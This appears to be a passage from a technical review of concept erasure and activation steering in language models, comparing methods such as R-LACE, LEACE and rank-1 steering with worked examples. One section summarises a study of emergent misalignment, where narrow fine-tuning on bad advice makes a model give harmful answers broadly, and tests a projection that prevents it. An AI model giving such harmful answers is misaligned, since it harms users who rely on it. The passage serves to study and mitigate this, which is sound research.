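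The cosine between the probe's direction and the R-LACE direction was 0.6, so deleting the probe's direction left 80% of the R-LACE direction's length in place (√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8). The classes separate cleanly along the probe's direction, while they differ by a large amount along the R-LACE direction. Many directions were needed because of the search, not because of how GPT-2 represents gender.

A compact direction is not necessarily selective, though. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, R-LACE found a direction whose deletion damaged the model's output on every topic. R-LACE's objective does not penalize damage to other concepts. The experiment does not show whether a more careful search would have found a less harmful direction or whether gender overlaps too much with other features in that model to be erased selectively.

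Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared the same two erasers on a different concept, whether an answer is correct. They ran questions with correct and incorrect answers through language models and recorded the activation at the last token of each answer. They then measured how well a probe could tell correct from incorrect answers, by AUROC, before and after erasure:

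| Model | Before erasure | After R-LACE | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

R-LACE reduced classification accuracy to chance in all five models, while INLP left a usable signal in each. The difference again comes from how the two methods search for directions to remove. Cho and colleagues also found that, within a subspace of a few dimensions, classifying activations by comparing their distances to the two class means worked about as well as a trained probe. Correct and incorrect answers therefore differ mainly in their average activation, and a single direction can capture that difference.

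But Cho and colleagues point out that deleting one direction could succeed even if the model stored correctness in eight dimensions. To estimate the number of dimensions, they used distributed alignment search. This method learns k directions such that swapping the activations' components along them between a correct and an incorrect answer flips the predicted label. Performance peaked at k between one and five.

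This is weaker evidence about the model than it may appear, because the prediction came from a classifier trained on stored activations, not from the language model's output. The peaks were also shallow. In GPT-2, for instance, the AUROC was 0.751 with one dimension, 0.762 with five and 0.735 with 32. The erasure test likewise measured only what probes could decode. The evidence that models use the direction comes from steering. Qwen2 7B answered wrongly 61% of the time with the strongest push against correctness and 52% of the time with the strongest push towards it.

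Erasing a concept using one dataset may also leave it readable on another. A correctness probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, which also contains correct and incorrect answers. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and the absolute cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.08. Deleting one direction would therefore remove less than 1% of the other's squared length. Cho and colleagues did not test erasure across datasets, but an edit that reduces TruthfulQA probes to chance could have little effect on HaluEval probes.

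### What the output layer recovers after LEACE

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, measured how much information about a concept remains after erasure, without training a probe. They deleted a concept direction from the last activation before the output layer and examined the model's next-word probabilities. For grammatical number, they measured how much information the edited activation still gave the model about whether the next verb should be singular ("walks") or plural ("walk").

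Measuring this directly can make a perfect edit look like a failure. Suppose a model's text contains only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. An edit could delete grammatical number exactly and leave the choice between going and walking intact, but grammatical number could still be inferred from the verb. The edited activation would still contain all 0.88 bits of information about it. Because of the dependence limit, removing those bits would mean deleting the verb's meaning as well.

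To avoid this, Guerner and colleagues break the dependence by splitting each activation into a part along the concept direction and a remainder. They combine the remainder from one context with concept parts drawn at random from others, then average the model's word probabilities over these combinations. In the example, a context about walking would now produce "walks" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%, so the choice of verb no longer reveals the number.

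By this measure, deleting the direction found by LEACE removed 78% of the information about grammatical number in GPT-2 Large and 76% in Llama 2. It removed 57% of the information about grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, and from 29% to 84% of the information about sentiment toward aspects of a restaurant, such as its food or noise. The average over all tests was 64%.

The models could therefore often use the information about the concept that LEACE left behind. This does not contradict the theorem, because the output layer's softmax over the vocabulary is not a linear predictor. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining information was nonlinear or whether features correlated with the concept had caused LEACE to erase a poor direction. Erasing a better direction would help only in the second case.

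### Other routes to the same concept

A concept can also survive an edit because the model gets it from somewhere the edit did not touch. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, which uses standard attention in only every fourth layer. The prompt gave a table pairing languages with letters, followed by a passage of text, and the model had to give the letter for the passage's language. Mazaheri then replaced the residual stream at the last few tokens of the prompt with activations from a prompt whose passage was in a different language. The model often answered with the letter that the original prompt's table assigned to the new language. The inserted activations therefore carried the language, and the model looked up the letter afterwards.

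To find out which part of the activations was responsible, Mazaheri deleted the direction that most directly raises the probability of the new language's name. This reduced the share of answers that followed the new language, but more than half the effect remained. Deleting a random direction, scaled to remove the same amount of the activation, had almost no effect. So the model used the language direction, but something else in the residual stream also carried information about the language.

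Overlap between languages does not seem to explain this. The directions for the 20 languages had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.50, but deleting only the part of a direction that was perpendicular to the other 19 had about the same effect. The overlap bound suggests that this edit need not be very destructive. If every pair had a cosine of exactly 0.5, deleting one direction while keeping the other 19 would require an amplification of only 1.38. The experiment does not rule out that deleting a different single direction would remove the rest of the information, because Mazaheri derived the direction from its effect on the output and did not search for the one whose deletion works best.

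The model may also restore a concept after an edit. When Mazaheri inserted the new language at layer 33, later layers showed no trace of it. About half of it survived when inserted at layer 36, and nearly all of it survived when inserted at layer 39 or later. The edit changed only the last few tokens, so the passage was still in the original language. Mazaheri thinks that attention read the language from the passage again. Hiding the passage after the edit would test this, but Mazaheri did not do so. Later layers could instead have overwritten the inserted value. If attention did restore the original language, erasing it at the last tokens in an early layer would also fail, whichever direction the researcher chose.

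In the same study, a single linear probe could often identify a passage's language even when the model did not need it to answer the question. The probe was right 81% of the time when the question asked for the language, and 57.5% of the time when the question asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right 9% of the time.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a case in which a concept returned to the same directions that an edit had cleared. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one topic can make it give harmful answers about unrelated topics. To look for the cause, Nadaf ran identical answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences between the activations defined a small "persona" subspace. Projecting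 this subspace out of the residual stream on every forward pass during fine-tuning lowered the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

Editing the model's weights afterwards did not work. Three different edits left the harmful tendency in place, and in one case about 97% of the persona component re-formed inside the cleared subspace. Choosing better directions might not have helped, because the component came back in the directions the edit had targeted. A projection applied on every forward pass removes whatever reaches the subspace, whichever part of the model wrote it, while a weight edit stops only the writes it changes. That may explain why only the projection succeeded. However, the projection was not selective, since it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning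 data. Nadaf tested only this one model.

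## Why a single steering vector reaches a ceiling

Steering only has to add enough of a concept to change the output, without finding every copy of it. But the same steering vector can work on one input and fail on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a significant share of inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector made the intended behaviour less likely.

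Researchers disagree about whether the ceiling comes from estimation error or a geometric limit. In the first case, a good vector exists but takes many attempts to find. In the second, the concept points in different directions on different inputs, so any single vector has to be a compromise.

### The search for a layer and a strength

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that the main obstacle to rank-1 steering is the search. Rank-1 steering means adding a multiple of one vector at one layer. They steered three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) towards 20 concepts, including humour, hedging, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, and ran 29,254 evaluations in total.

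For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposite instructions and 100 questions. Running every pair on every question gave 500 activation differences per layer, and their mean was the steering vector. Another language model then gave the steered answers two scores from 0 to 100, one for how strongly they expressed the concept and one for coherence. Utility is the average of the two scores. A vector that produces strong but garbled humour, with scores of 100 and 20, has a lower utility (60) than one that scores 80 on both.

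The best layer and strength for steering varied widely between concepts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer was 5 for a professional tone and 45 for references to charts and graphs, and the best strength ranged from 1 to 4.5. So a study that uses the same layer and strength for every concept can make a steerable concept look unsteerable.

To narrow the search, Robertson and colleagues measured each layer's alignment, the average cosine between pairs of activation differences at the last token of the prompt. They then restricted an automatic search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment. This reduced the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2 to reach 95% of the best utility found in a run, but the best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average.

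### Disagreement within and across questions

The activation differences for a concept can disagree for two reasons, which Robertson and colleagues separate by splitting the alignment A into two averages. The average cosine between differences that come from the same question but different instruction pairs is γ. The average cosine between differences from different questions is λ. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs share a question, so

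A = 0.008γ + 0.992λ

A low γ means the instruction pairs give different directions for the concept even on a single question. Better instructions or averaging can reduce this variation. When γ is high and λ is low, the pairs give similar directions on each question, but the shared direction changes from question to question. More data will not help then, because even a precisely estimated average is a compromise between those directions.

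Concept granularity is the ratio

G = γ / A

which is almost the same as γ/λ. The following examples show how it depends on the source of the disagreement:

| What the direction depends on | γ | λ | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Independent errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The instruction pair | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

In the top row, all five instruction pairs give the direction (1, 0) on half of the questions and (0, 1) on the other half. The pairs give the same direction on any one question, but two randomly chosen questions share a direction only half the time. The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5), which lies 45 degrees from both directions. To move an activation by 1 along (1, 0) using this vector, we have to add (1, 1), which also moves it by 1 along (0, 1), a direction that this question does not need. Adding a larger multiple of the vector can therefore make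 up for the poor fit, but it also adds more of the unwanted direction, which may make the text less coherent.

In the middle row, each difference is one shared direction plus its own random error. The alignment is again 0.5, but averaging 500 differences nearly cancels the errors and recovers the shared direction.

The bottom row shows why granularity can fall below 1, as it does for half of the concepts in Gemma 3 27B. Each instruction pair keeps its own direction across questions, and the directions of different instruction pairs have a cosine of 0.5. Two differences from the same question always come from different instruction pairs, so their cosine is 0.5. Two differences from different questions come from the same instruction pair a fifth of the time, and then their cosine is 1. Low granularity can therefore reflect variation between instruction pairs as well as stability across questions.

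Measured granularities ranged from 0.73 to 1.30, far from the 2 of the extreme example.

### Granularity and the best utility found

Across the 60 combinations of model and concept, concepts with higher granularity tended to have a lower best utility found (r = −0.46), with granularity accounting for about 21% of the variance. They also took more trials to steer well (r = 0.44).

The relationship is much weaker in Gemma 3 27B, where most concepts reached a utility of around 90. Calculated from the paper's tables, the correlation with utility is −0.17 in that model, compared with −0.52 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.46 in Llama 3.3 70B. Apathy (74.2) and self-deprecation (76.2) had the lowest utility in Gemma 3 27B. Prompting the model to show these traits did worse, with average utilities of 63.7 and 68.4, mainly because the judge rated the answers as incoherent. The low ceiling for these concepts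 therefore seems to come partly from the scoring rather than from the limits of a single vector.

Robertson and colleagues also tested remedies for three kinds of avoidable error:

- They scaled every activation difference to length 1 before averaging, so that a few very long ones could not dominate.
- They averaged only the instruction pairs that agreed with one another.
- They searched more layers when the prompt and the answer had different alignment profiles.

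Robertson and colleagues report that the restricted search, together with these remedies, found a stronger intervention than the standard search in 50 of the 60 cases and never a weaker one. However, they also report four cases in which the restricted search still lost more than one point after they added layers. The comparison therefore presumably takes the best result from several variants, and extra attempts would raise the best score somewhat even if the remedies did nothing.

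The gains were mostly modest and occurred mainly in low-granularity concepts. High-granularity concepts stayed near the level their granularity predicted, regardless of how the vector was built. The Golden Gate Bridge was an exception in Gemma 3 27B. It has the sixth-highest granularity of the 20 concepts, but scaling the differences to equal length raised its utility by 6.5 points, the largest gain from that remedy. Its utility still reached only 81.9, compared with an average of 87.2.

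Robertson and colleagues divided the variance of the directions into three parts to find the source of the disagreement. The question accounted for 42%, the instruction pair for 16%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 42%. The last part also includes any random error, because each combination had only one answer. These percentages describe the directions of the activation differences and do not show how much of the variation in steering results each factor causes.

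The researchers then used this breakdown to build new vectors for eight concepts. Giving less weight to inconsistent instruction pairs changed utility by only 0.1 points, and dropping the most inconsistent pair lowered it by 0.7. Steering along the direction in which the questions differed most lowered utility by 18.8 points, because that direction was nearly perpendicular to the concept.

From this, Robertson and colleagues conclude that no way of constructing a single vector can remove the effect of the question. But they built all their vectors from stored activation differences and never trained one for its effect on the output. In the sentiment experiments on Pythia-1.4b, a direction trained that way flipped three times as many outputs as the difference of means did. Their best utilities are therefore lower bounds on what a single vector can achieve.

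### Predictors at a fixed layer

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 master's thesis put online in 2026, looked for properties of the activations that predict whether steering will be reliable. It used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. It computed each behaviour's vector as the mean activation difference over 250 questions, then measured how much the vector changed Llama 2 7B's preference for the answer matching that behaviour on 500 other questions.

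Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in a similar direction to their mean, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along that direction. The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a single vector cannot approximate a model's nonlinear representation of a behaviour.

However, these predictors cannot distinguish a nonlinear representation from a noisy estimate. In the granularity example, the concept whose direction depends on the question and the concept with independent errors have the same alignment, with each activation difference having a cosine of about 0.71 with the mean. But the mean is almost exactly the right direction for the concept with independent errors, whereas for the other concept it is a compromise between the directions for different questions.

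The thesis also used layer 13 for every behaviour, so some of the unreliable ones might have worked better at another layer. In their earlier study, Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in two models. Both models may represent those behaviours in a complicated way, but the datasets may also be responsible. Part of the unreliability came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as A over B.

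### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Robertson and colleagues compare concepts, while *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why one vector has different effects on different inputs. The paper keeps the assumption that concepts are directions but allows the directions to overlap, as they must when there are more concepts than dimensions.

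Let r be the representation of the model's original output, and r′ the representation of a fluent output that expresses the target concept. The difference between them is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

d = r′ − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i and αᵢ is the size of its contribution. The line along d is the axis of the cylinder for this input. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts sum to zero because the contributions add up to d, which lies along the axis. For example, if d = (2, 0), the target concept might contribute (1, 1) and a change of tone (1, −1). Their perpendicular parts, 1 and −1, cancel.

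The perpendicular parts can lie in many dimensions, so Gao and colleagues summarize them in a two-dimensional normal plane. One of its directions is the target's perpendicular part, and the other is the main direction among the perpendicular parts of the remaining concepts. A steering vector pushes the representation along the axis and usually also sideways within the plane. The direction of the sideways push is called its phase. In some sectors of the plane, the sideways push promotes the target concept, which then appears at a lower steering strength, while in others it promotes competing concepts, which delay or suppress the target.

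*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao et al., 2026) gives two theorems about how well we can predict the effects of steering. The first states that the steering vector and the axis are enough to predict the size of the push within the plane. The second states that they are not enough to predict which sectors are sensitive, because many mixtures of concepts can add up to the same d. Two inputs could therefore have the same axis but respond to the same sideways push in opposite ways. The paper concludes that average trends are reliable but outcomes for single inputs are not, and that this instability comes from the geometry rather than noise.

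### How far the definitions support the conclusion

The hypothesis describes an idealized space in which each point corresponds to one output, so moving a point changes the output. In a real model, steering changes a hidden layer, and the later layers respond nonlinearly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis is a conceptual framework and not a directly verifiable property of a model. The argument also has problems even within the idealized space.

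The theorem about size uses the length of the steering vector's component perpendicular to the axis. In three dimensions, this equals the length of the vector's component in the normal plane. In higher dimensions, the two lengths can differ, so one does not predict the other. For example, suppose the axis is the first of four coordinates and the plane contains the second and third. The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) has a perpendicular length of 1, all of it in the plane, while (1, 0, 0, 2) has a perpendicular length of 2, none of it in the plane.

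The definition of a sensitive sector is also ambiguous, because it depends on weights that are not unique. A sector is sensitive if, when the push within the plane is written as a weighted sum of the concepts' perpendicular parts, the target's weight exceeds the total weight of the other concepts. Suppose the target and two other concepts have perpendicular parts t, p and q of equal length, 120 degrees apart, so that t + p + q = 0. A push equal to t can be written with weights 1, 0 and 0, which makes the sector sensitive. The same push also equals 3t + 2p + 2q, which makes the sector insensitive because the other concepts' total weight is 4 and the target's is 3.

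For the proof, Gao and colleagues instead measure how far the push points along each concept's perpendicular part. They compare a case in which the other concepts' combined pull is weaker than the target's with a case in which it is stronger. Neither case is possible. The perpendicular parts sum to zero, so the other concepts' combined pull is always as strong as the target's and in the opposite direction. A sideways push therefore favours the target whenever it points towards the target's own perpendicular part. If the target makes a positive contribution to d, anyone who knows the target's direction and the axis can work out which way to push. Anyone who doesn't know the target's direction has to estimate which way to push.

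The hypothesis can still explain why a single vector fails on some inputs. It defines steering along an input's axis, d, as the ideal way to produce the target concept, so a vector fails on that input only because it deviates from d. For a single input, the failure is due to vector quality, because a better vector exists. Geometry becomes the cause when one vector is used for many inputs whose axes point in different directions. Robertson and colleagues give the same explanation for high-granularity concepts, and it does not require a normal plane or sectors.

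### Tests on 100 concepts

Gao and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, such as C++ syntax, in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They later repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 14B and got similar results. They found the axis for each input by comparing the activation for the ordinary prompt with the activation for the same prompt plus an instruction to express the concept.

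One test gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to this axis. When more of this part remained, both the target concept and nonsensical output appeared at lower steering strengths. This fits the hypothesis, but removing part of the vector also shortens it. Shortening the vector without changing its direction would probably also raise the strength needed for both effects, so the test would need to compare vectors of equal length.

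The researchers also tested whether the angle between the steering vector and the axis predicts how easily a concept can be steered. They fitted a product of powers of the angle's sine and cosine, and found that the correlation had a single peak as they varied the total exponent. They take this as evidence that the axis determines the normal plane. But for each total, they chose the split between the two exponents that gave the highest correlation, and the formula is an assumption. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence for a relationship with the angle than for a particular plane.

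The researchers also tested whether inputs with similar axes respond to a vector at similar strengths, and found almost no correlation (−0.03 in Gemma 2B and 0.02 in Qwen2.5 14B). They interpret this as evidence that the axis does not determine the sensitive sectors. Similarity between axes is a poor predictor here, but the strength at which a concept first appears in a short generated answer is a noisy measurement. A different predictor or a less noisy measurement might reveal a relationship.

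To look for the cylinder itself, Gao and colleagues trained 20 vectors of different lengths for each input to make a chosen output more likely. They used the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. Together, the three directions explained 95% of the variance. This is partly due to the method. All 20 vectors started as multiples of the same activation difference, so a single direction would have explained all of their variance before training.

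Across many points on the cylinder, the average loss (how unlikely the chosen output was) varied by 6.05 along the axis but only by 0.51 between phases. On cylinders with random directions, it varied by 1.59 along the axis and 0.07 between phases. Phase therefore seems to matter, but much less than distance along the axis. If losses were averaged over inputs before phases were compared, differences between sectors could have partly cancelled, and the effect of phase on a single input could be larger. In some examples the effect was strong, with the target concept disappearing in one sector but persisting in another.

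### Different vectors with the same effect

In the master's thesis, seven ways of wording the training prompts produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a possible reason in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that many vectors with different directions can have the same effect on the output.

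For a small steering strength α, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv. The matrix J describes how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If another vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv

so adding n to the steering vector makes no difference. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although they are 79 degrees apart.

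The proof leaves a gap because J changes from prompt to prompt. In two dimensions, for example, if one prompt's output depends only on the first coordinate and another's only on the second, each prompt has a direction that does not affect its output, but no direction leaves both outputs unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations for 200 prompts instead of measuring J, and found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts cannot reveal more than 200 dimensions. More importantly, steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary could still have a strong effect.

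The experimental evidence does not depend on this proof. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models towards five traits, including formality and politeness, with and without a random perpendicular direction added to each steering vector. They scored the traits in the outputs with classifiers and compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. The average difference was 0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. Vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar trait scores, with differences below 0.27, although the cosines between the vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

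The vector with the cosine of −0.54 is surprising because it points partly away from the vector it supposedly matches. The two could have similar scores because both raised the trait equally or because neither changed it much. The reported differences are only between steered outputs, so they cannot distinguish these explanations.

Steering Qwen towards formality moved its next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the perpendicular vector moved the scores further than steering had. The later layers therefore responded to the added vectors, even though the classifiers detected little change in the trait. In a separate test, the classifiers found larger differences, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these larger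 differences to noise in the classifiers.

If several vectors produce the same behaviour, we can learn less about the model from any one of them, but each is still useful for control. Any vector that makes text more formal can be used for that purpose, though the choice could matter if the vectors affect other concepts differently. However, anyone who claims to have found the model's formality direction has to explain why the other vectors, which work equally well, are not that direction. In the example with two coordinates, someone who took (1, 5) to be the formality direction would wrongly conclude that the second coordinate has something to do with formality.

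This also weakens the link between granularity and a ceiling. In the granularity example, the concept's direction is (1, 0) on half the questions and (0, 1) on the other half. If the later layers use only the sum of the two coordinates, both directions and their mean have the same effect when applied at the same strength. A single vector then works perfectly on every question, even though the granularity is 2. Directions that differ between questions create a ceiling only if the later layers respond differently to them.

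### The shares of search and geometry

No study here measures how much of the variation in steering results comes from search and how much from geometry. Robertson and colleagues attribute most of the practical difficulty to search and the remaining ceiling to rotation across questions. Granularity accounts for 21% of the variance in the best utility, or 3% in Gemma 3 27B alone. The other 79% includes differences between models and in how coherent the judge finds each concept. It is not the share due to search, because the best utility is measured after a search.

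Gao and colleagues attribute the variation between inputs to geometry, but their evidence does not rule out a poorly matched vector or noisy measurements as the cause. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also favours a geometric explanation, but it tested only one layer, so it could not measure how much searching across layers would have helped. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not estimate how much of the variation comes from geometry and how much from other causes, and their results imply that a difference in direction does not by itself establish a geometric limit.

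Researchers could measure the ceiling directly by training one vector for its effect on the output across all questions and a separate vector for each question, choosing the best layer and strength in both cases. If the separate vectors worked better on new answers to the same questions, the difference would be the loss in performance from using only one.

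## Side effects of steering on other concepts

A steering vector that reliably produces the target concept can still change concepts it should leave alone. The experiments on granularity would mostly have missed this, because the judge scored only the target concept and coherence. For example, a vector meant to make answers funnier would have lost no points for also making them less formal. To measure such side effects, researchers have to track several concepts at once.

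### Steering one of four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts with 11 possible values in total: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder to represent each activation using a few learned features.

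Before steering any features, the researchers checked how well the features predicted the concepts. Most features helped predict only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and a probe typically needed about ten to reach its best accuracy. The researchers therefore expected that steering a single feature would hardly affect other concepts, but might change its own concept too little.

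To test this, they took the feature that correlated most strongly with each value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and let the forward pass continue. A probe on the last layer then measured how much the log-odds of every value changed. (The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the value.) They calculated two scores:

- Selectivity is the change in the target value divided by the total change in the values of all other concepts when the target's feature is steered.
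- Independence is the same change in the target value divided by the total change that the other concepts' features cause in it.

For example, suppose steering the feature for "positive" changes the log-odds of "positive" by 2 and the log-odds of each of the eight values of voice, tense and domain by 0.5. The feature's selectivity is 2/(8 × 0.5) = 0.5. If steering the features for those eight values changes the log-odds of "positive" by 0.25 each, its independence is 2/(8 × 0.25) = 1. Neither score counts changes among values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive should make it less negative.

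The table gives the mean scores, with the highest score for any value in brackets. The three autoencoders differ in how they limit the number of active features, and the SSAE also learns from differences between pairs of sentences.

| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
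| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| SSAE | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |

At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine values, so each is on average about half as large as the intended effect. The score also counts side effects on voice and tense twice, because raising the log-odds of "past" lowers the log-odds of "present" by the same amount. Even so, the features were far less selective than expected from their predictive scores.

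These autoencoders were trained on data in which two chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science, had a correlation of 0.1. Raising the correlation to 0.9 did not consistently make steering worse. The mean selectivity of the Top-K autoencoder fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma.

The best features did much better than the average. One SSAE feature in Pythia reached a selectivity of 1.29 at the higher correlation. In Gemma, one value had an independence of 1.67, so its own feature changed it more than the features of all the other concepts combined. For some concepts, a single feature can therefore give fairly selective control.

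The low averages also do not prove that a geometric limit applies to the other concepts. Mueller and colleagues steered only one of the several features that carried each concept, and a different feature might have been more selective. They cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output.

### Side effects that add up

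When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the target changed by almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each feature separately (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so interactions between features do not explain the side effects.

Features can have additive effects without being selective. Suppose steering one feature raises sentiment by 2 and domain by 1, while steering another raises sentiment by 1 and domain by 2. Steering both raises each concept by 3, the sum of the separate effects, yet each feature changes both concepts. If the later layers were linear, the effects of any two steering vectors would add in this way, even if the vectors were nearly parallel.

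Additive effects could make it possible to cancel side effects by combining features. In this example, steering with the first feature at double strength and subtracting the second would raise sentiment by 3 and leave domain unchanged. This works only if effects stay proportional at negative strengths, and the researchers tested only positive ones. If it works, the poor selectivity of single features is partly estimation error, because a combination of them would be a better steering vector.

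### Features with many close neighbours

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feature's overlap with other features predicts how strongly it has to be steered. The paper measured overlap as neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's direction and the 50 closest directions in the autoencoder. Neighbour density can be calculated before any steering because it requires only the autoencoder's weights.

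The researchers selected features related to refusal and added each one's direction to the activations at increasing strengths. They recorded the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features, 89 of the 100 selected features reached this threshold. Among these, the rank correlation between neighbour density and the required strength was −0.435, so features in denser neighbourhoods tended to be easier to steer.

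Khan and colleagues think that a feature's neighbours, the features with similar directions, help steer the model toward refusal. Adding αv changes the projection onto a neighbour's direction by αc, where c is the cosine between that direction and v. If the neighbour also promotes refusal, this change adds to the intended effect. In one test, the neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with the mean refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

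The correlation was as strong as −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B but only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it disappeared near the output of Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, it was close to zero among the features that reached the threshold. Even where neighbour density ranked the features fairly well, it predicted the strength needed poorly.

The researchers did not test whether steering crowded features has larger side effects, and the answer could depend on the steering strengths used in the comparison. Suppose a crowded feature has a cosine of 0.5 with its neighbour and needs a strength of 2 to work, while a more isolated feature has a cosine of 0.3 and needs a strength of 5. At a strength of 1, steering the crowded feature moves its neighbour more (0.5 against 0.3), but at the strength each feature needs, it moves its neighbour less (1 against 1.5).

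### The least damaging steering vector

Instead of looking for a feature with small side effects, we can adjust the steering vector to reduce them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define damage as the average squared change in the readings along other feature directions f. If steering moves an activation from h to x, the damage is

E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with Σ = E[ffᵀ]

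The matrix Σ penalizes movement in a direction that many features share. COAST searches for the x that does the least damage among all vectors with the same length as h and a chosen cosine with the target direction d.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST replaces Σ with the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations, E[hhᵀ], estimated from 100,000 tokens. This matrix gives more weight to features that are often or strongly active, and it accounts for features that tend to be active together.

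If the objective penalizes changes in every direction equally, the solution has a closed form called Slerp, which rotates h towards d until the cosine between them reaches the chosen value. There is no closed form in general, so COAST starts from the Slerp solution and improves it by gradient descent.

The problem becomes simpler if the length of the activation may change. Suppose the steering vector Δ must raise the reading along d by 1. The least damaging choice is then

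Δ = Σ⁻¹d / (d·Σ⁻¹d)

For example, let the target direction be (1, 0) and let two other features have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Ordinary steering adds (1, 0), which changes the other readings by 0.8 and 0. Adding up the squared changes gives a damage of 0.64. Any vector (1, y) raises the target reading by the same amount and has a damage of

(0.8 + 0.6y)² + y²

The total damage is lowest, at 0.47, when y is about −0.35, and the other readings change by 0.59 and −0.35. The best vector reduces the damage by about a quarter, partly by changing a feature that ordinary steering did not change.

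No value of y eliminates the damage, because the other two feature directions span the plane, as in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart. If (0.8, 0.6) were the only other feature, y = −1.33 would avoid all damage. In any number of dimensions, zero damage is possible if and only if the target direction is not a linear combination of the other feature directions, which is also the condition for an exact linear edit.

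### What the weighting protects

COAST may give little protection to a concept that is important but rare. If the feature (0.8, 0.6) in the example has a tenth of the other feature's weight, the best y is −0.05. The feature's reading then changes by 0.77, almost as much as with ordinary steering. Users can protect such a concept by choosing different weights, but they have to identify it first.

The definition of damage also assumes that the model reads each feature along the same direction that represents it. In the earlier truth example, the probe vector (0, 1.25) reads the unrelated feature perfectly, although that feature lies along (0.6, 0.8). If later layers also use this probe vector, steering along the truth direction, (1, 0), does no harm. The formula nevertheless assigns it a damage of 0.36 and assigns a lower damage to (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). Adding that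 vector would lower the later layers' reading of the unrelated feature by 0.94. A vector that minimizes this damage can therefore do more harm than the original vector.

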